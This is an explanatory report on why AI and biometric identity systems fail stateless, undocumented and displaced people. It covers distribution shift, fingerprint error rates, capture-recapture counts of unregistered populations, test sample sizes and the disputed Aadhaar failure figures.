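# How AI systems perform on people missing from official records and training data

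## Who is missing from records and training data, and why systems then fail

Governments and aid agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to confirm identities, find duplicate registrations, estimate ages, choose which households receive aid and answer questions. Many of these systems compare a person with an entry in an official list, such as a civil, voter, refugee or welfare register. Most also contain a model, a program that engineers adjust ("train") on many examples and then test on separate ones. Stateless, undocumented and displaced people are often missing from the register, the examples or both. The system may then refuse them or give a wrong answer about them, and the developer's test results may not reveal these failures.

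### Three overlapping groups

Treaty law defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers its national under its law. This definition is hard to apply because, as Manby (2025) explains in *Statelessness and digital identity*, it requires facts about a person's birth, parents and residence, the law of every state that might be relevant, and evidence that officials will accept. Most stateless people live in the country where they were born. Very few countries have a procedure for recognising statelessness, so most stateless people are not recorded as stateless in any official file.

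An undocumented person here means someone who cannot prove their identity, age or nationality with official papers. Newspapers often use the word for people who lack permission to live in a country, which is a separate condition. A displaced person is someone who has had to flee their home, whether across a border (a refugee or asylum seeker) or within their country (an internally displaced person).

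A person can belong to one of these groups without belonging to another. Manby points out that some stateless people hold several documents, none of which recognises a nationality. Some people with no papers turn out to be nationals once somebody helps them to prove it. Statelessness and displacement overlap heavily among the Rohingya of Myanmar. UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026), the UN Refugee Agency's yearly statistical report, counts about 1.8 million stateless Rohingya at the end of 2025, of whom 84 per cent were also displaced. Worldwide, though, only about 1.6 million of the 4.5 million stateless people in the report were displaced, and most of the 931,000 in Côte d'Ivoire were not.

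### What the counts leave out

UNHCR's *Figures at a glance* has the newest figures, which are preliminary. At the end of June 2026, there were 118.2 million displaced people, including 69.4 million inside their own countries, and about 4.7 million stateless people. *ID4Africa speakers urge legal identity inclusion for refugees, stateless persons* (2026), from the trade outlet Biometric Update, uses an older figure of 4.4 million stateless people, which is consistent with the total at the end of 2024.

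Neither stateless figure is a complete count. The end-2025 figure drew on reports from 100 countries, and some countries with a known stateless population reported nothing, which is why UNHCR calls the true number "likely to be much higher". The figure also includes people of undetermined nationality, some of whom may turn out to have one. It also changes with how much effort officials put into registration. Much of the recent rise in Bangladesh came from new biometric enrolment of Rohingya, including people who had arrived in earlier years. The displacement total omits people displaced by disasters, about 13.6 million at the end of 2025.

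The usual source for figures on people without identity documents is the World Bank's Identification for Development programme (ID4D). According to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, more than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, and over half of them are children whose births were never registered. The World Bank's *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset* states that there is no single recognised measure of legal identity, although people often quote the 800 million figure as the number "without legal identity". The estimate combines adults' survey answers about whether they own an ID with birth registration rates for children.

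Clark, Metz and Casher (2022), in *ID4D Global Dataset 2021*, warn that the surveys behind this estimate may fail to reach the poorest people and those in conflict areas, who are the least likely to have an ID. Telephone surveys will overestimate ID ownership where buying a SIM card requires an ID. The birth registration data for 93 countries were more than five years old. The estimate also does not capture separate identity systems for non-nationals. Successive estimates do not form a time series, and the fall from about 1 billion in the 2018 estimate to 850 million in 2021 reflects changes of method and new data as well as real progress.

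The dataset's main limitation, stated in an earlier World Bank *Data Note* (2018), is that it cannot provide information about gaps in ID coverage among migrants, refugees and stateless persons. The 800 million therefore cannot be broken down to show how many are stateless or displaced, and the totals should not be added together. They show that the problem is large, but they are nearly useless for working out how many people a particular agency's system will miss, which takes a separate local estimate.

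### No record, wrong record, no training data

People can be missing in three ways, and the remedies differ.

A person may have no record. A search of the register for a child whose birth nobody registered returns nothing.

Some people have a record that gives the wrong birth date, name, nationality or legal category. Manby notes that mis-registration can do serious harm even to people who keep their legal residence. At a 2026 conference in Abidjan, Biometric Update reported, Patrick Eba of UNHCR asked for a clear way to correct the records of people recorded "under the wrong category". Records also become outdated. The UN agency for Palestine refugees had 486,300 refugees on its register in Lebanon, but after a digital identity check it estimated that 228,300 were living there at the end of 2025. UNHCR attributes the drop to the change from counting registrations to counting residents. Any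 system that treated the register as a list of residents would have planned for more than twice the estimated number of residents.

A person may also be absent from the training or test data, whether or not they have official papers. For example, a refugee may have a valid passport, a residence card and correct entries in every register, and phone a helpline that uses automatic speech recognition. If the developers had no recordings of her language, the system will fail her just as it would fail her undocumented neighbour. But a man with no papers who speaks a major language may be well served by the same helpline.

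Registering people therefore solves only the problem of missing records. The Rohingya whom officials enrolled in Bangladesh in 2025 now have records, but enrolling them did not improve any AI model.

### How a change of population breaks a model

A model's training distribution is the population and conditions from which its examples came. Distribution shift is any difference between these and the population and conditions in which the system is used. It comes in several forms, and the form determines whether anyone can predict the damage. In each form, the model receives an input (a photograph, a recording, a row of household data) and is supposed to produce the correct answer.

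In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Suppose a face-matching system errs on 1 per cent of indoor photographs and 6 per cent of photographs in harsh sunlight. If the test set is 95 per cent indoor and the rest in harsh sunlight, the test error is 1.25 per cent. In a camp where officers take 80 per cent of the photographs in harsh sunlight and the rest indoors, the error will be 5 per cent, four times as high. Anyone who knows the new mix can predict this increase from the old test results.

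In concept shift, the inputs may look the same while the correct answer changes. Suppose a model for directing aid has learned from village data that families with metal roofs are better off. In a camp where an agency has given every family a metal roof, the roof no longer indicates income. Reweighting the village results will not reveal this, so somebody has to find out what families in the camp earn.

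In the remaining case, which matters most for people who are on no list, the new population includes inputs unlike any in the training data. These inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD). For example, if every recording in a speech system's training and test sets is in Arabic or English, a call in Rohingya is OOD. A system built to output Arabic or English words may well output some anyway.

The usual test score cannot predict error here because it is an average over test examples, none of which come from the missing group. Two models could agree on every Arabic and English recording, and so earn identical scores, yet behave quite differently on Rohingya. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) explains this mathematically using the support of a distribution, which is roughly the region where its examples can occur. Training data determines the relation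 between input and correct answer only within its own support. Outside it, the training data leaves that relation arbitrary, so any average that includes the outside region is arbitrary too.

A little arithmetic shows the consequence. Let q be the share of the new population that falls outside the training region. Then

overall error = (1 − q) × error inside + q × error outside.

If the test error of 2 per cent still holds for people the data cover, and q, the share left out, is one tenth, the overall error can be anywhere from 1.8 to 11.8 per cent. For the people left out, it can be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent. The model may do well on them, but the test score does not measure this.

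Standard methods often avoid this difficulty by assuming that the two populations overlap. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), an earlier paper on the same theory, gives causal inference and importance sampling (a way of reweighting data) as examples. The sunlight calculation above also assumes overlap, because without outdoor photographs in the test set there would have been no 6 per cent figure to reweight.

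Chen and Xia derive an upper limit on the error that remains valid when the supports differ. It starts from the error on the old population and adds terms for how far the inputs have moved and how much the correct answers differ between old and new inputs, paired mostly with near neighbours. It assumes that small changes in input produce only limited changes in the model's output. Measuring the change in correct answers also requires examples from the new population with the correct answers attached. These were already available for the enzyme prediction task and two image benchmarks on which Chen and Xia tried their method, but for people whom nobody has recorded, someone must first collect them.

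### What the error rates count

Systems that recognise people by fingerprint, iris or face have their own error rates, which are easy to overinterpret. An invented example helps to distinguish these rates.

Suppose 10,000 people entitled to food aid come to a desk to enrol their fingerprints. The scanner cannot capture a usable print from 200 of them, so the failure-to-enrol rate is 2 per cent. The other 9,800 enrol and return a month later to collect their food. The system compares each person's new print with the stored one and fails to match 98 of them. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two samples from the same person that the system fails to match, here 98 in 9,800, or 1 per cent. Meanwhile, 1,000 people who are not entitled to aid each try to collect on somebody else's record, and the system accepts one of them. The false match rate (FMR) is the share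 of comparisons between samples from two different people that the system wrongly matches, here 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent.

The agency should care about what happens to people. An exclusion error occurs when the programme refuses or misses an entitled person, and an inclusion error occurs when it accepts someone who is not entitled. If the desk has no fallback procedure for when the scanner or the comparison fails, there are 298 exclusion errors and one inclusion error. The FNMR omits the 200 people without usable prints because the system never made a comparison for them.

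The link between the two kinds of rate also depends on the task. A false match at the food desk lets the wrong person in, but in a search for duplicate enrolments it can exclude an entitled newcomer, because they appear to be someone who has already enrolled.

### Three points of loss

The 10,000 people in the example all reached the scanner. Suppose the programme was meant for 13,000, but 2,000 never came and another 1,000 came but could not register because they lacked the national ID number required on the form. The programme has now failed 3,298 of the 13,000, about 25 per cent, while the FNMR is still 1 per cent. These people drop out at different points, which should have separate names.

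Non-arrival means that people never reach the system. The office may be too far away, or they may be afraid of it. In the 2021 survey that Clark and colleagues used, roughly 40 per cent of adults without an ID gave distance as a reason, and about 18 per cent said they were not comfortable giving their personal information. Non-arrival can also happen when no travel is required. In the World Bank's more recent data, about 41 per cent of adults without an ID said they could not buy a SIM card, and someone without their own telephone may not appear in a system that uses telephone records.

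Rule refusal occurs when a fixed requirement turns people away, however good the model behind it is. Such requirements are common. The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* page reports that in at least 90 of 175 countries everyone registering for the national identity system must present a birth certificate, though at least 60 countries offer some alternative to people without the usual documents. Opening a bank account requires the national ID in 65 of the 73 countries with data. Some requirements are oversights. Jason Tucker, in *Statelessness Studies in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes online forms whose list of nationalities has no "stateless" option, and observes that the omission spreads because developers reuse and resell such systems. Failure to enrol is also rule refusal in practice, because a device that discards a poor fingerprint leaves the matching model with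 nothing to compare.

A related refusal occurs when a scoring system lacks the data to produce any score. In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, Catherine Tucker (2025) wants auditors and regulators to treat a missing prediction as a fairness problem in its own right. This is a good point, because an audit that compares only the scores a system has produced leaves out everyone who received none.

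Confident error is the loss of people who reach the model and receive a wrong answer that looks like any other answer. The 98 false non-matches in the example are losses of this kind. Of the three points of loss, only confident error produces an input that a model could flag as unfamiliar. Better detection of unfamiliar inputs may therefore help some of the 98, but it cannot help the 3,000 who never reached the scanner. An agency that spends its whole budget on the model does not address most of its exclusion errors.

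### Citizenship bias

Jason Tucker argues that these problems may continue after a stateless person acquires a nationality. He uses the term "citizenship bias" for the shortage of good data about stateless people that results from their exclusion from state systems, and he claims that its effects outlast statelessness.

He describes two mechanisms. First, companies and agencies have already collected, sold and blended datasets that reflect life without a nationality, and nobody updates them when the people concerned become citizens. A model trained on these datasets may repeat the old pattern of refusal. Second, if a community never had access to a service, its members do not appear in the service's history, and developers may not think of them as potential users.

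Granting someone nationality changes an entry in a register, but it almost certainly changes nothing in a model that engineers have already trained. Official statistics on stateless people are also thin, and UNHCR has figures by both age and sex from only 29 countries. Poor official statistics don't establish that a particular training set has gaps, however, and the claim that either problem leads to continued exclusion rests on argument. Tucker argues by analogy with Caroline Criado-Pérez's work on medicine, where research based on male bodies left women worse served. His actual example of harm is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax agency demanded repayment from tens of thousands of people whom a system had marked as fraud risks, with ethnic minorities and people on lower incomes hit hardest. The scandal is evidence that automated profiling can harm minorities, but it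 does not concern people who used to be stateless.

Tucker reports no error rate for new citizens and does not trace any dataset from a period of statelessness into a working system. In the article, he writes that a system would "likely" go on excluding such a community, but the evidence supports only the "may" that Tucker (2025) uses in *We Need to Start Talking About Artificial Intelligence and Statelessness*, a shorter piece for a university blog.

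The claim is at least testable. UNHCR counts 659,100 people who acquired a nationality or had one confirmed between 2014 and 2025, including 19,200 in Thailand in 2025. A researcher with access to a benefits or identity system could compare their refusal rates with those of longstanding citizens of the same age, district and income. A difference would show that something persists after naturalisation. To learn whether old data or missing data caused it, the researcher would also need to see what went into the model.

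## Counting the people a system would miss and testing it on them

An agency can often estimate how many people are missing from its register by taking two incomplete lists and checking how many people appear on both. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

### Two lists and their overlap

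Suppose a food programme in one town has a list of 600 displaced people, a clinic has a list of 500, and 200 people are on both. Write n1 and n2 for the lengths of the lists, m for the overlap and N for the unknown total. The food list includes 200 of the clinic's 500 patients, or 40 per cent. If the clinic's patients are no more and no less likely than other displaced people to be on the food list, then that list also covers 40 per cent of everyone:

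n1 / N = m / n2, so N = (n1 × n2) / m = (600 × 500) / 200 = 1,500.

Together the lists name 900 different people, which leaves 600 on neither.

The population must also stay the same while the lists are made, and the records must be matched correctly. If 20 of the 200 matches are missed because names are spelled differently, the estimate rises to 1,667. If 100 people on the food list had left town before the clinic drew up its list, the correct estimate is 1,250.

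Agencies that aren't allowed to link records by name can ask people whether they are registered. Gerritse, van der Heijden and Bakker (2015), in *Sensitivity of Population Size Estimation for Violating Parametric Assumptions in Log-linear Models*, give an invented example in which 150 of 200 Polish hospital patients in the Netherlands say they are in the population register. If the register holds 40,000 Polish people, the estimated total is 40,000 / 0.75, or about 53,300, so about 13,300 are missing from the register. This method depends on patients answering truthfully.

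An agency can make the first list itself. In the protocol for a study of migrant sex workers in Marseille, *Effectiveness of a Community Empowerment Intervention to Improve Access to Pre-exposure Prophylaxis*, organisations hand out safety whistles for 15 days. Women who say in a later survey that they received one must pick it out from photographs, and those who succeed are counted as being on both lists.

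### When one list leads to the other

The hardest condition to meet is that being on one list is unrelated to being on the other. If clinic nurses send their patients to the food programme, the overlap m grows, and the estimate shrinks because m is the denominator. If the nurses sent every patient, m would be 500 and the estimate would be 600, which implies that nobody is missing, however many people neither organisation has met. The estimate is also too low when some people are easier for both organisations to reach. For example, a family near the town centre may be on both lists while a family in an outlying settlement is on neither. The estimate is too high when people who get help from one organisation don't need to go to the other.

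Gerritse and colleagues show how to calculate the error in the estimate when the lists are related. If the lists are unrelated, the number of people on neither is the number on the first only, times the number on the second only, divided by the number on both, or 400 × 300 / 200 = 600. An odds ratio measures how strongly the lists are related. It is the odds that someone on the food list is also on the clinic's, divided by the same odds for someone who is not on the food list. A ratio of 1 means the lists are unrelated, while a ratio of 2 doubles the missing group to 1,200 and raises the total to 2,100. The true ratio cannot be calculated from the two lists, because they supply only three counts and the estimate uses all three.

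Gerritse and colleagues compared the Dutch population register with a police register of crime suspects and found that the consequences vary greatly between groups.

| | Afghan, Iraqi and Iranian nationals, 2007 | Polish nationals, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| On both registers | 1,085 | 374 |
| Population register only | 26,254 | 39,488 |
| Police register only | 255 | 1,445 |
| Estimated total if odds ratio is 0.5 | 30,679 | 117,591 |
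| Estimated total if odds ratio is 1 | 33,764 | 193,874 |
| Estimated total if odds ratio is 2 | 39,935 | 346,442 |

The population register included 81 per cent of the Afghan, Iraqi and Iranian suspects but only 21 per cent of the Polish ones, because many Polish workers were in the country temporarily. The Polish estimate is therefore mostly a guess about unseen people, and any error in the odds ratio changes that guess proportionally. The estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval, about 177,000 to 212,000, does not include this uncertainty because it is calculated assuming an odds ratio of 1. The method is weakest for the groups that a register covers worst, which are the groups an agency most needs to count.

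A third list helps because it includes some of the people the first two missed. Suppose a legal-aid office in the same town has a list of 525 people. Of these, 50 are on both earlier lists, 100 on the food list only, 75 on the clinic's only and 300 on neither. These counts give an odds ratio of (50 × 300) / (100 × 75) = 2. Among people not on the legal-aid list, 150 are on both earlier lists, 300 on the food list only and 225 on the clinic's only. If the same odds ratio holds for them, 2 × 300 × 225 / 150 = 900 people are on no list. Adding the 1,200 people on at least one list gives an estimated total of 2,100, compared with 1,500 from the first two lists alone.

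This calculation still assumes that the food and clinic lists are related in the same way among people unknown to the legal-aid office, and no data from the three lists can check that. Adding more lists does not remove the uncertainty. In *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2019) re-examined a British government estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery, which he had built from six lists. A small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and some reasonable ways of choosing a model would have picked one of those. In *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Binette and Steorts (2021) suggest a partial check: building subsets of the data whose true size is known and seeing how close the method comes.

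### A disputed count in the Netherlands

The Dutch government has repeatedly commissioned estimates of how many people live in the country without legal residence. Many have passports, so not all are undocumented in the sense used here, but they too are missing from the population register. In *Schattingen illegaal in Nederland verblijvende vreemdelingen 2012-2013*, Van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Gils (2015) estimated the number at 35,530 for the year to June 2013, with a 95 per cent interval of 22,881 to 48,179. The police had stopped 2,459 of them.

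The researchers had only one list, of police stops, so they used repeat stops in place of a second list. If everyone has the same average number of stops a year, λ, and stops happen independently, the number of stops per person follows a Poisson distribution. The number of people stopped twice is then λ/2 times the number stopped once, and the number never stopped is 1/λ times the number stopped once. Among non-Europeans whom the authorities had not verifiably removed from the country, the police stopped 1,139 people once, 57 twice and 6 three times. So λ is about 2 × 57 / 1,139, or 0.1, and roughly 11,400 people were never stopped. The full model let λ vary with sex, age, nationality, region and the reason for the stop, and gave 15,529. The researchers then applied its results to people who had been removed, and scaled up the number of Europeans by the same ratio of estimated to observed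 people, so the whole figure depends on the 63 people whom the police stopped more than once.

Each assumption can fail, and van der Heijden and colleagues explain whether most of these failures would make the estimate too high or too low. The estimate is too low if some people are more visible to the police than others in ways the model omits. It is too high if people come and go during the year, or spend part of it in detention, where the police cannot stop them again. A first stop may also change the chance of a second, because an officer recognises the person or the person becomes more careful. The researchers tested for differences in visibility that the model had omitted and found none that were statistically significant, but the test had little power with only 63 repeats. They had no suitable data on detention.

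Measuring Irregular Migration (MIrreM), a research project covering 20 countries, is more critical. In its review of methods, MIrreM (2023) calls the assumptions of capture-recapture "highly problematic" for irregular migrants, partly because they avoid the police but may still use health services, and partly because contact with one authority makes a person more visible to others.

The revision of the 2009 estimate supports the critics. Van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Gils (2011), in *Schattingen illegaal in Nederland verblijvende vreemdelingen 2009*, first estimated 97,145 people, with a confidence interval of 60,667 to 133,624, and warned that this was probably too high. They later learned that the border police's records did not separate residents from people arriving for the first time or passing through. Without those records, the estimate for the same year fell to 41,835, well below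 the original interval, which allowed for chance but not for records that included the wrong people.

MIrreM (2026) advises journalists to report a minimum and a maximum for such populations, and the advice suits agencies too. Even a wide range can show an agency whether to plan a fallback desk for hundreds of people or tens of thousands.

### Recruiting testers without a list

To learn how well a system works for the people it might miss, an agency has to find some of them and ask them to try it. Recruiting at the enrolment desk would leave out everyone who never goes there. Researchers who survey hidden populations have three main ways to find people elsewhere.

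Time-location sampling selects people at places the group visits, such as markets, places of worship or phone shops. Researchers randomly choose places, then periods of time, then people who are present. *Surveying immigrants without sampling frames*, by Reichel and Morales, describes a version that begins with long fieldwork to list the places. Interviewers ask each respondent which of the listed places they usually visit, because someone who visits five is more likely to be selected than someone who visits one and should count for less in the results. People who visit none cannot be selected, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. A survey of immigrants in Hungary, Italy and Portugal used this version. Reichel and Morales judged its results meaningful on basic characteristics, with some departures from the census. The survey covered only people who held legal status or were renewing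 it, so it is weak evidence about people who hide.

In respondent-driven sampling, a few first recruits, or "seeds", each invite people they know, who then invite others. Researchers also ask how many members of the group each person knows, since well-connected people are more likely to be invited. *Using Respondent-Driven Sampling (RDS) to Identify the Healthcare Needs among Women* describes a survey of Venezuelan women in Brazil that grew from nine seeds to 1,268 participants in Boa Vista in less than a month. But the method cannot reach people without contacts in the group, and Reichel and Morales say the assumption that everyone is connected is sometimes "heroic". According to *Overview and Methodology of the National HIV Behavioral Surveillance Among Transgender Women*, a group whose members recruit only each other may be overrepresented if recruitment stays within it, or underrepresented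 if recruitment never reaches it. Choosing varied seeds reduces this risk.

Recruiting through chains of acquaintances also yields less information per person than random sampling, because friends resemble each other. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)*, a review of methods, reports a simulation on 85 known networks of sex workers and drug users. The variance of the estimates, a measure of how much they differ from one sample to the next, was typically 5 to 10 times that of simple random sampling, so 300 people recruited this way would give estimates about as precise as 30 to 60 chosen at random.

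Recruiting through shelters, charities and community associations is the easiest of the three methods and the most likely to make the system look better than it is. These organisations know people who have already found help, possibly including help with papers or forms. *Health status and living conditions of north-bound migrant minors in Mexico*, which recruited in shelters, warns that its findings may not hold for migrants outside them. It also says that caregivers may have felt obliged to take part, or to give certain answers, to avoid conflict with the organisations helping them. A tester who depends on the shelter for a bed may likewise feel obliged to say that a chatbot was useful. Observed results, such as whether the scanner captured a print, are therefore safer evidence than testers' opinions.

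Where an agency recruits testers matters, whichever method it uses to find them. WorldPop's *New geospatial method transforms how refugee populations are counted and surveyed* reports that nearly half of the refugees in Cameroon live in rural areas outside the camps and cities, so a test confined to camps and cities would miss them. An agency that uses two recruitment methods that miss different people, such as approaching people at markets and following chains of acquaintances, can at least see whether the error rate depends on how it found the testers.

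### How many people a test needs

Suppose 1 per cent of users face an error rate of 40 per cent and everyone else a rate of 2 per cent. The overall rate is 0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × 2, or about 2.4 per cent. Few managers would investigate a rise from 2 to 2.4 per cent, yet this 1 per cent of users experiences about a sixth of all the errors. A random test of 1,000 users would include only about ten people from the group. The agency therefore has to recruit people from the group separately, in much larger numbers than their share of users, and report their error rate on its own.

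A small test can find no errors even when the system makes them. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1 per cent error rate and 300 cases, that chance is about 5 per cent, so an error-free result is still just compatible with a true rate of 1 per cent. The highest plausible error rate after an error-free test is roughly 3/n, which is about 10 per cent for 30 cases.

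When a test does find errors, the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of cases. Five errors in 50 cases give a rate of 10 per cent, with a margin of about 8 points. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives a range of roughly 4 to 21 per cent. An agency could not tell from this result whether the error rate is tolerable or as high as one person in five.

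The table gives the sample sizes needed for some common aims. Its last column assumes that recruiting people through acquaintances makes the variance five times as large, which is the low end of the simulated range.

| Aim of the test | Random sample | Recruitment through acquaintances |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out a rate above 5%, if no errors occur | 59 | 295 |
| Rule out a rate above 1%, if no errors occur | 299 | 1,495 |
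| Measure a rate near 10% to within 5 points | 139 | 695 |
| Measure a rate near 10% to within 3 points | 385 | 1,925 |

These are numbers of people, not photographs. Three hundred photographs of 30 people are not 300 independent cases, because a face that is difficult for the system will probably be difficult in all ten of its photographs. Comparing two groups takes even more people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 4 per cent and 2 per cent, a test needs about 1,140 people in each group.

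It may not be possible to test that many people from a small community, in which case the result should be reported as a wide range. Pooling the community with a larger group would narrow the range, but the average would hide the problem again.

### When nobody knows the right answer

To count a system's errors, testers need the right answer for each case, which engineers call the label. Some labels are easy to create. A tester who takes two fingerprints from the same person minutes apart knows that they should match, even without knowing who the person is. But a person's true age, income or legal identity may be unknown to everyone else present, and sometimes to the person too. Developers often use an earlier official decision as the label instead, so the test measures how often the system agrees with the official.

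Testing a model by how often it agrees with officials can be misleading. In an invented example, officials decide whether young people are under 18 and get 20 per cent of cases wrong, and a model agrees with them in 95 per cent of cases. The model is right 85 per cent of the time if all its disagreements fall on their mistakes, and 75 per cent of the time if they all fall on their correct decisions. A perfect model would score lower on this test, because it would agree with the officials in only 80 per cent of cases. A model trained on the officials' past decisions has a further advantage, because it may have learned their mistakes.

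Testing only people with reliable papers avoids the officials' errors but changes who is tested. People with birth certificates may differ from people without them in where they grew up, how they have lived and how they look in a photograph. Their results apply to undocumented people only if those differences do not affect the model's performance, which is in doubt. The same question applies to the UK Home Office's test images for age estimation, discussed later.

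Better labels usually cost more. For income, interviewers can record in detail what a household consumes. For age, several assessors can each make an estimate without seeing the others' answers. The spread of their estimates gives some idea of how uncertain the label is, though they may all share a bias. Where no independent label exists, evaluators should report the result as "agreement with caseworkers" rather than accuracy.

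### What a test report should contain

A buyer or regulator needs at least the following to judge whether a system is fit for people whom no list covers:

- The number of people the programme is meant to serve, and a range for how many are missing from the register. The report should name the lists behind the estimate and give the result with the odds ratio halved and doubled.
- How, where and when the testers found their participants, how many refused, and who could not have been reached that way.
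- Results for each group separately, with the number of people tested and a margin of error. A group with too few people to judge should appear as "unknown".
- Losses before the model made any decision, including people who never arrived, people turned away by a rule and failures to enrol. Wrong acceptances and wrong refusals should have separate figures.
- The source of the right answers and how often that source is itself wrong.
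- The version of the system, its settings, the equipment and the conditions of the test, so that a later buyer can see whether their own differ.
- What happened to each person the system failed, and how long it took to put the mistake right.

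## Enrolling and verifying people by fingerprint, iris and face

Biometric verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. Software compares a new image of their finger, iris or face with the record stored under the name or card number they give. This one-to-one comparison differs from a search for duplicates, which covers the whole database.

### From scanner to decision

Aadhaar, run by the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), is the largest biometric identity system in the world. UIDAI had issued about 1.42 billion identity numbers by August 2025, according to *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), a written answer to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Each number is linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a face photograph.

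Most physical causes of failure arise at capture, the first step. Manual work and old age wear down fingerprint ridges, burns or sweat can spoil a print, and leprosy can rule out fingerprints. Blindness can make an iris scan fail, and a cheap camera or harsh sunlight can ruin a face image. Frontline's *Regime of rejection* (2018) reports that ration-shop machines could not recognise the stained fingers of Delhi workers who press clothes with coal-heated irons.

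Next, software scores the quality of the image and rejects it if the score is too low. UNHCR's fingerprint software keeps capturing images for 30 seconds while lowering the required quality from a high level to the agency's minimum. This reduces failures to enrol, but a poor print that passes at enrolment may cause false non-matches for years. India's policy was to enrol everybody, whatever the quality of their images. *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems*, a set of slides by Nadhamuni, then UIDAI's head of technology, covers 84 million enrolments. Operators could capture neither fingerprints nor irises from 0.14 per cent of people. Fingerprints were poor for 2.9 per cent and irises for 3.0 per cent, but both were poor for only 0.23 per cent. Most people with poor fingerprints therefore had usable irises, but a shop with only a fingerprint scanner cannot verify them by iris.

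India's national auditor, the CAG, found that more than 73 per cent of the 30.4 million biometric updates in 2018-19 were voluntary updates by residents who paid a fee to replace faulty biometrics. The auditor concluded that the initial data had not been good enough.

The software then converts the image into a template, a numerical description of features such as the points where fingerprint ridges end or divide. It compares the new template with the stored one and calculates a similarity score. Two templates from the same finger are never identical, because pressure, moisture and angle vary. Children's fingerprints also change as they grow, while the stored template stays the same. If the stored template is on a central server, the software cannot compare the two without a connection.

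The system declares a match when the score is at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) and raises the false non-match rate (FNMR). A farmer with worn ridges gets lower scores even against her own record, so a rising threshold rejects her before it rejects people with clearer prints. One-to-one matching also depends on a score and a threshold, so it is probabilistic. Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, reported UIDAI's incorrect claim that its authentication was not probabilistic because it used one-to-one matching.

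After a failed match, the person can usually try again, perhaps with another finger. After several failures, there should be an exception procedure, such as a code sent to a phone or a decision by a staff member.

### When the same people keep failing

How much retries help depends on who is failing. Suppose 6 per cent of attempts fail and everyone gets three tries. If attempts are independent, the chance of failing all three is 0.06³, or about 0.02 per cent. In a programme with 10,000 people, about two would go home without food each month.

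Now suppose that 2 per cent of people have badly worn fingers and fail 90 per cent of the time. For the overall failure rate on first attempts to remain 6 per cent, everyone else must fail about 4.3 per cent of the time:

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 4.3% ≈ 6%.

After three tries, 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of the people with worn fingers are still locked out, and almost nobody else is. In total, about 147 in every 10,000 people in the programme are locked out, nearly 70 times as many as before, and they are mostly the same people every month. Someone with worn fingers would miss about nine monthly rations a year.

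An agency can tell these situations apart by calculating the failure rate separately for first, second and third tries. If failures were independent, the rate would be 6 per cent on every try. In the second example, it rises from 6 per cent on the first try to 30 per cent on the second and 81 per cent on the third, because people whose fingerprints consistently fail make up a growing share of those still trying.

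UIDAI's early tests suggest that real failures cluster like this. A study submitted to UIDAI in March 2012, which the Supreme Court of India later summarised, found that fingerprints could authenticate 98.13 per cent of the population in a rural setting. The remaining 1.87 per cent is close to the 2 per cent in the example. A UIDAI presentation reports a false rejection rate below 1 per cent when people use their two best fingers, but only for 98.2 per cent of the population. If the other 1.8 per cent always fail, the rate for everyone could be as high as 2.8 per cent.

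Frontline reported cases from Rajasthan that fit the pattern. Surveyors from a workers' and farmers' organisation met Kesi Devi, who had received her ration only once in a year because her biometrics did not match, and Gatu Devi, who had received hers only twice. Such cases show that the problem can persist for the same person, but not how common it is.

### The failure rates given to India's Supreme Court

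When India's government defended Aadhaar against a constitutional challenge in 2018, the Supreme Court heard very different figures for how often the system failed. The court's September 2018 judgment, *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India*, allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits.

The petitioners asked UIDAI for national and state figures on authentication failures, separately for fingerprints and irises. UIDAI replied that it could not give state figures because it did not track where authentications took place. Its national failure rates, which the Supreme Court of India reproduced, were 6.00 per cent for fingerprints and 8.54 per cent for irises. Yet the majority relied on a failure rate of 0.232 per cent when it rejected the argument about exclusion.

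| Rate | What it appears to count |
|---|---|
| 6.00% (fingerprints) | 36,962,619 "failed" out of 616,363,346 Aadhaar numbers |
| 8.54% (irises) | 927,132 "failed" out of 10,850,391 Aadhaar numbers |
| 0.232% | Probably three error rates from enrolment, added together |

The first two rates count Aadhaar numbers, in effect people, rather than attempts. UIDAI did not define "failed". If it means failing at least once, many of the 37 million people in the fingerprint row may have succeeded on their next try. If it means never succeeding, fingerprint authentication had shut out all 37 million.

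Very different failure rates can all be correct for the same scanner, depending on the denominator. In the earlier example, where failures are independent, the scanner fails on 6 per cent of attempts and about 0.02 per cent of visits. If each person visits once a month for a year, 52 per cent of people have at least one failed attempt, but only 0.26 per cent miss a ration.

However, the figure of 0.232 per cent probably has another origin. Nadhamuni's slides include three error rates from enrolment: operators could capture neither fingerprints nor irises from 0.14 per cent of people, the system wrongly flagged 0.057 per cent of new applicants as duplicates, and it missed 0.035 per cent of real duplicates. These add up to exactly 0.232 per cent. Subtracting this from 100 gives 99.768, which matches the accuracy of "99.76%" that UIDAI claimed in Court if the last digit is dropped. This explanation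 rests on the arithmetic, because the Court gave no derivation in its discussion of exclusion.

If this is right, the figure does not measure authentication. It isn't a meaningful total for enrolment either, because the three rates have different denominators and a missed duplicate is an inclusion error, not an exclusion error.

The worst of these figures for UIDAI came from a slide in its chief executive's presentation to the Court. The slide, reported in The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time*, showed that the authentication success rate for government services had fallen from 96.4 per cent in 2013 to 88 per cent in 2018.

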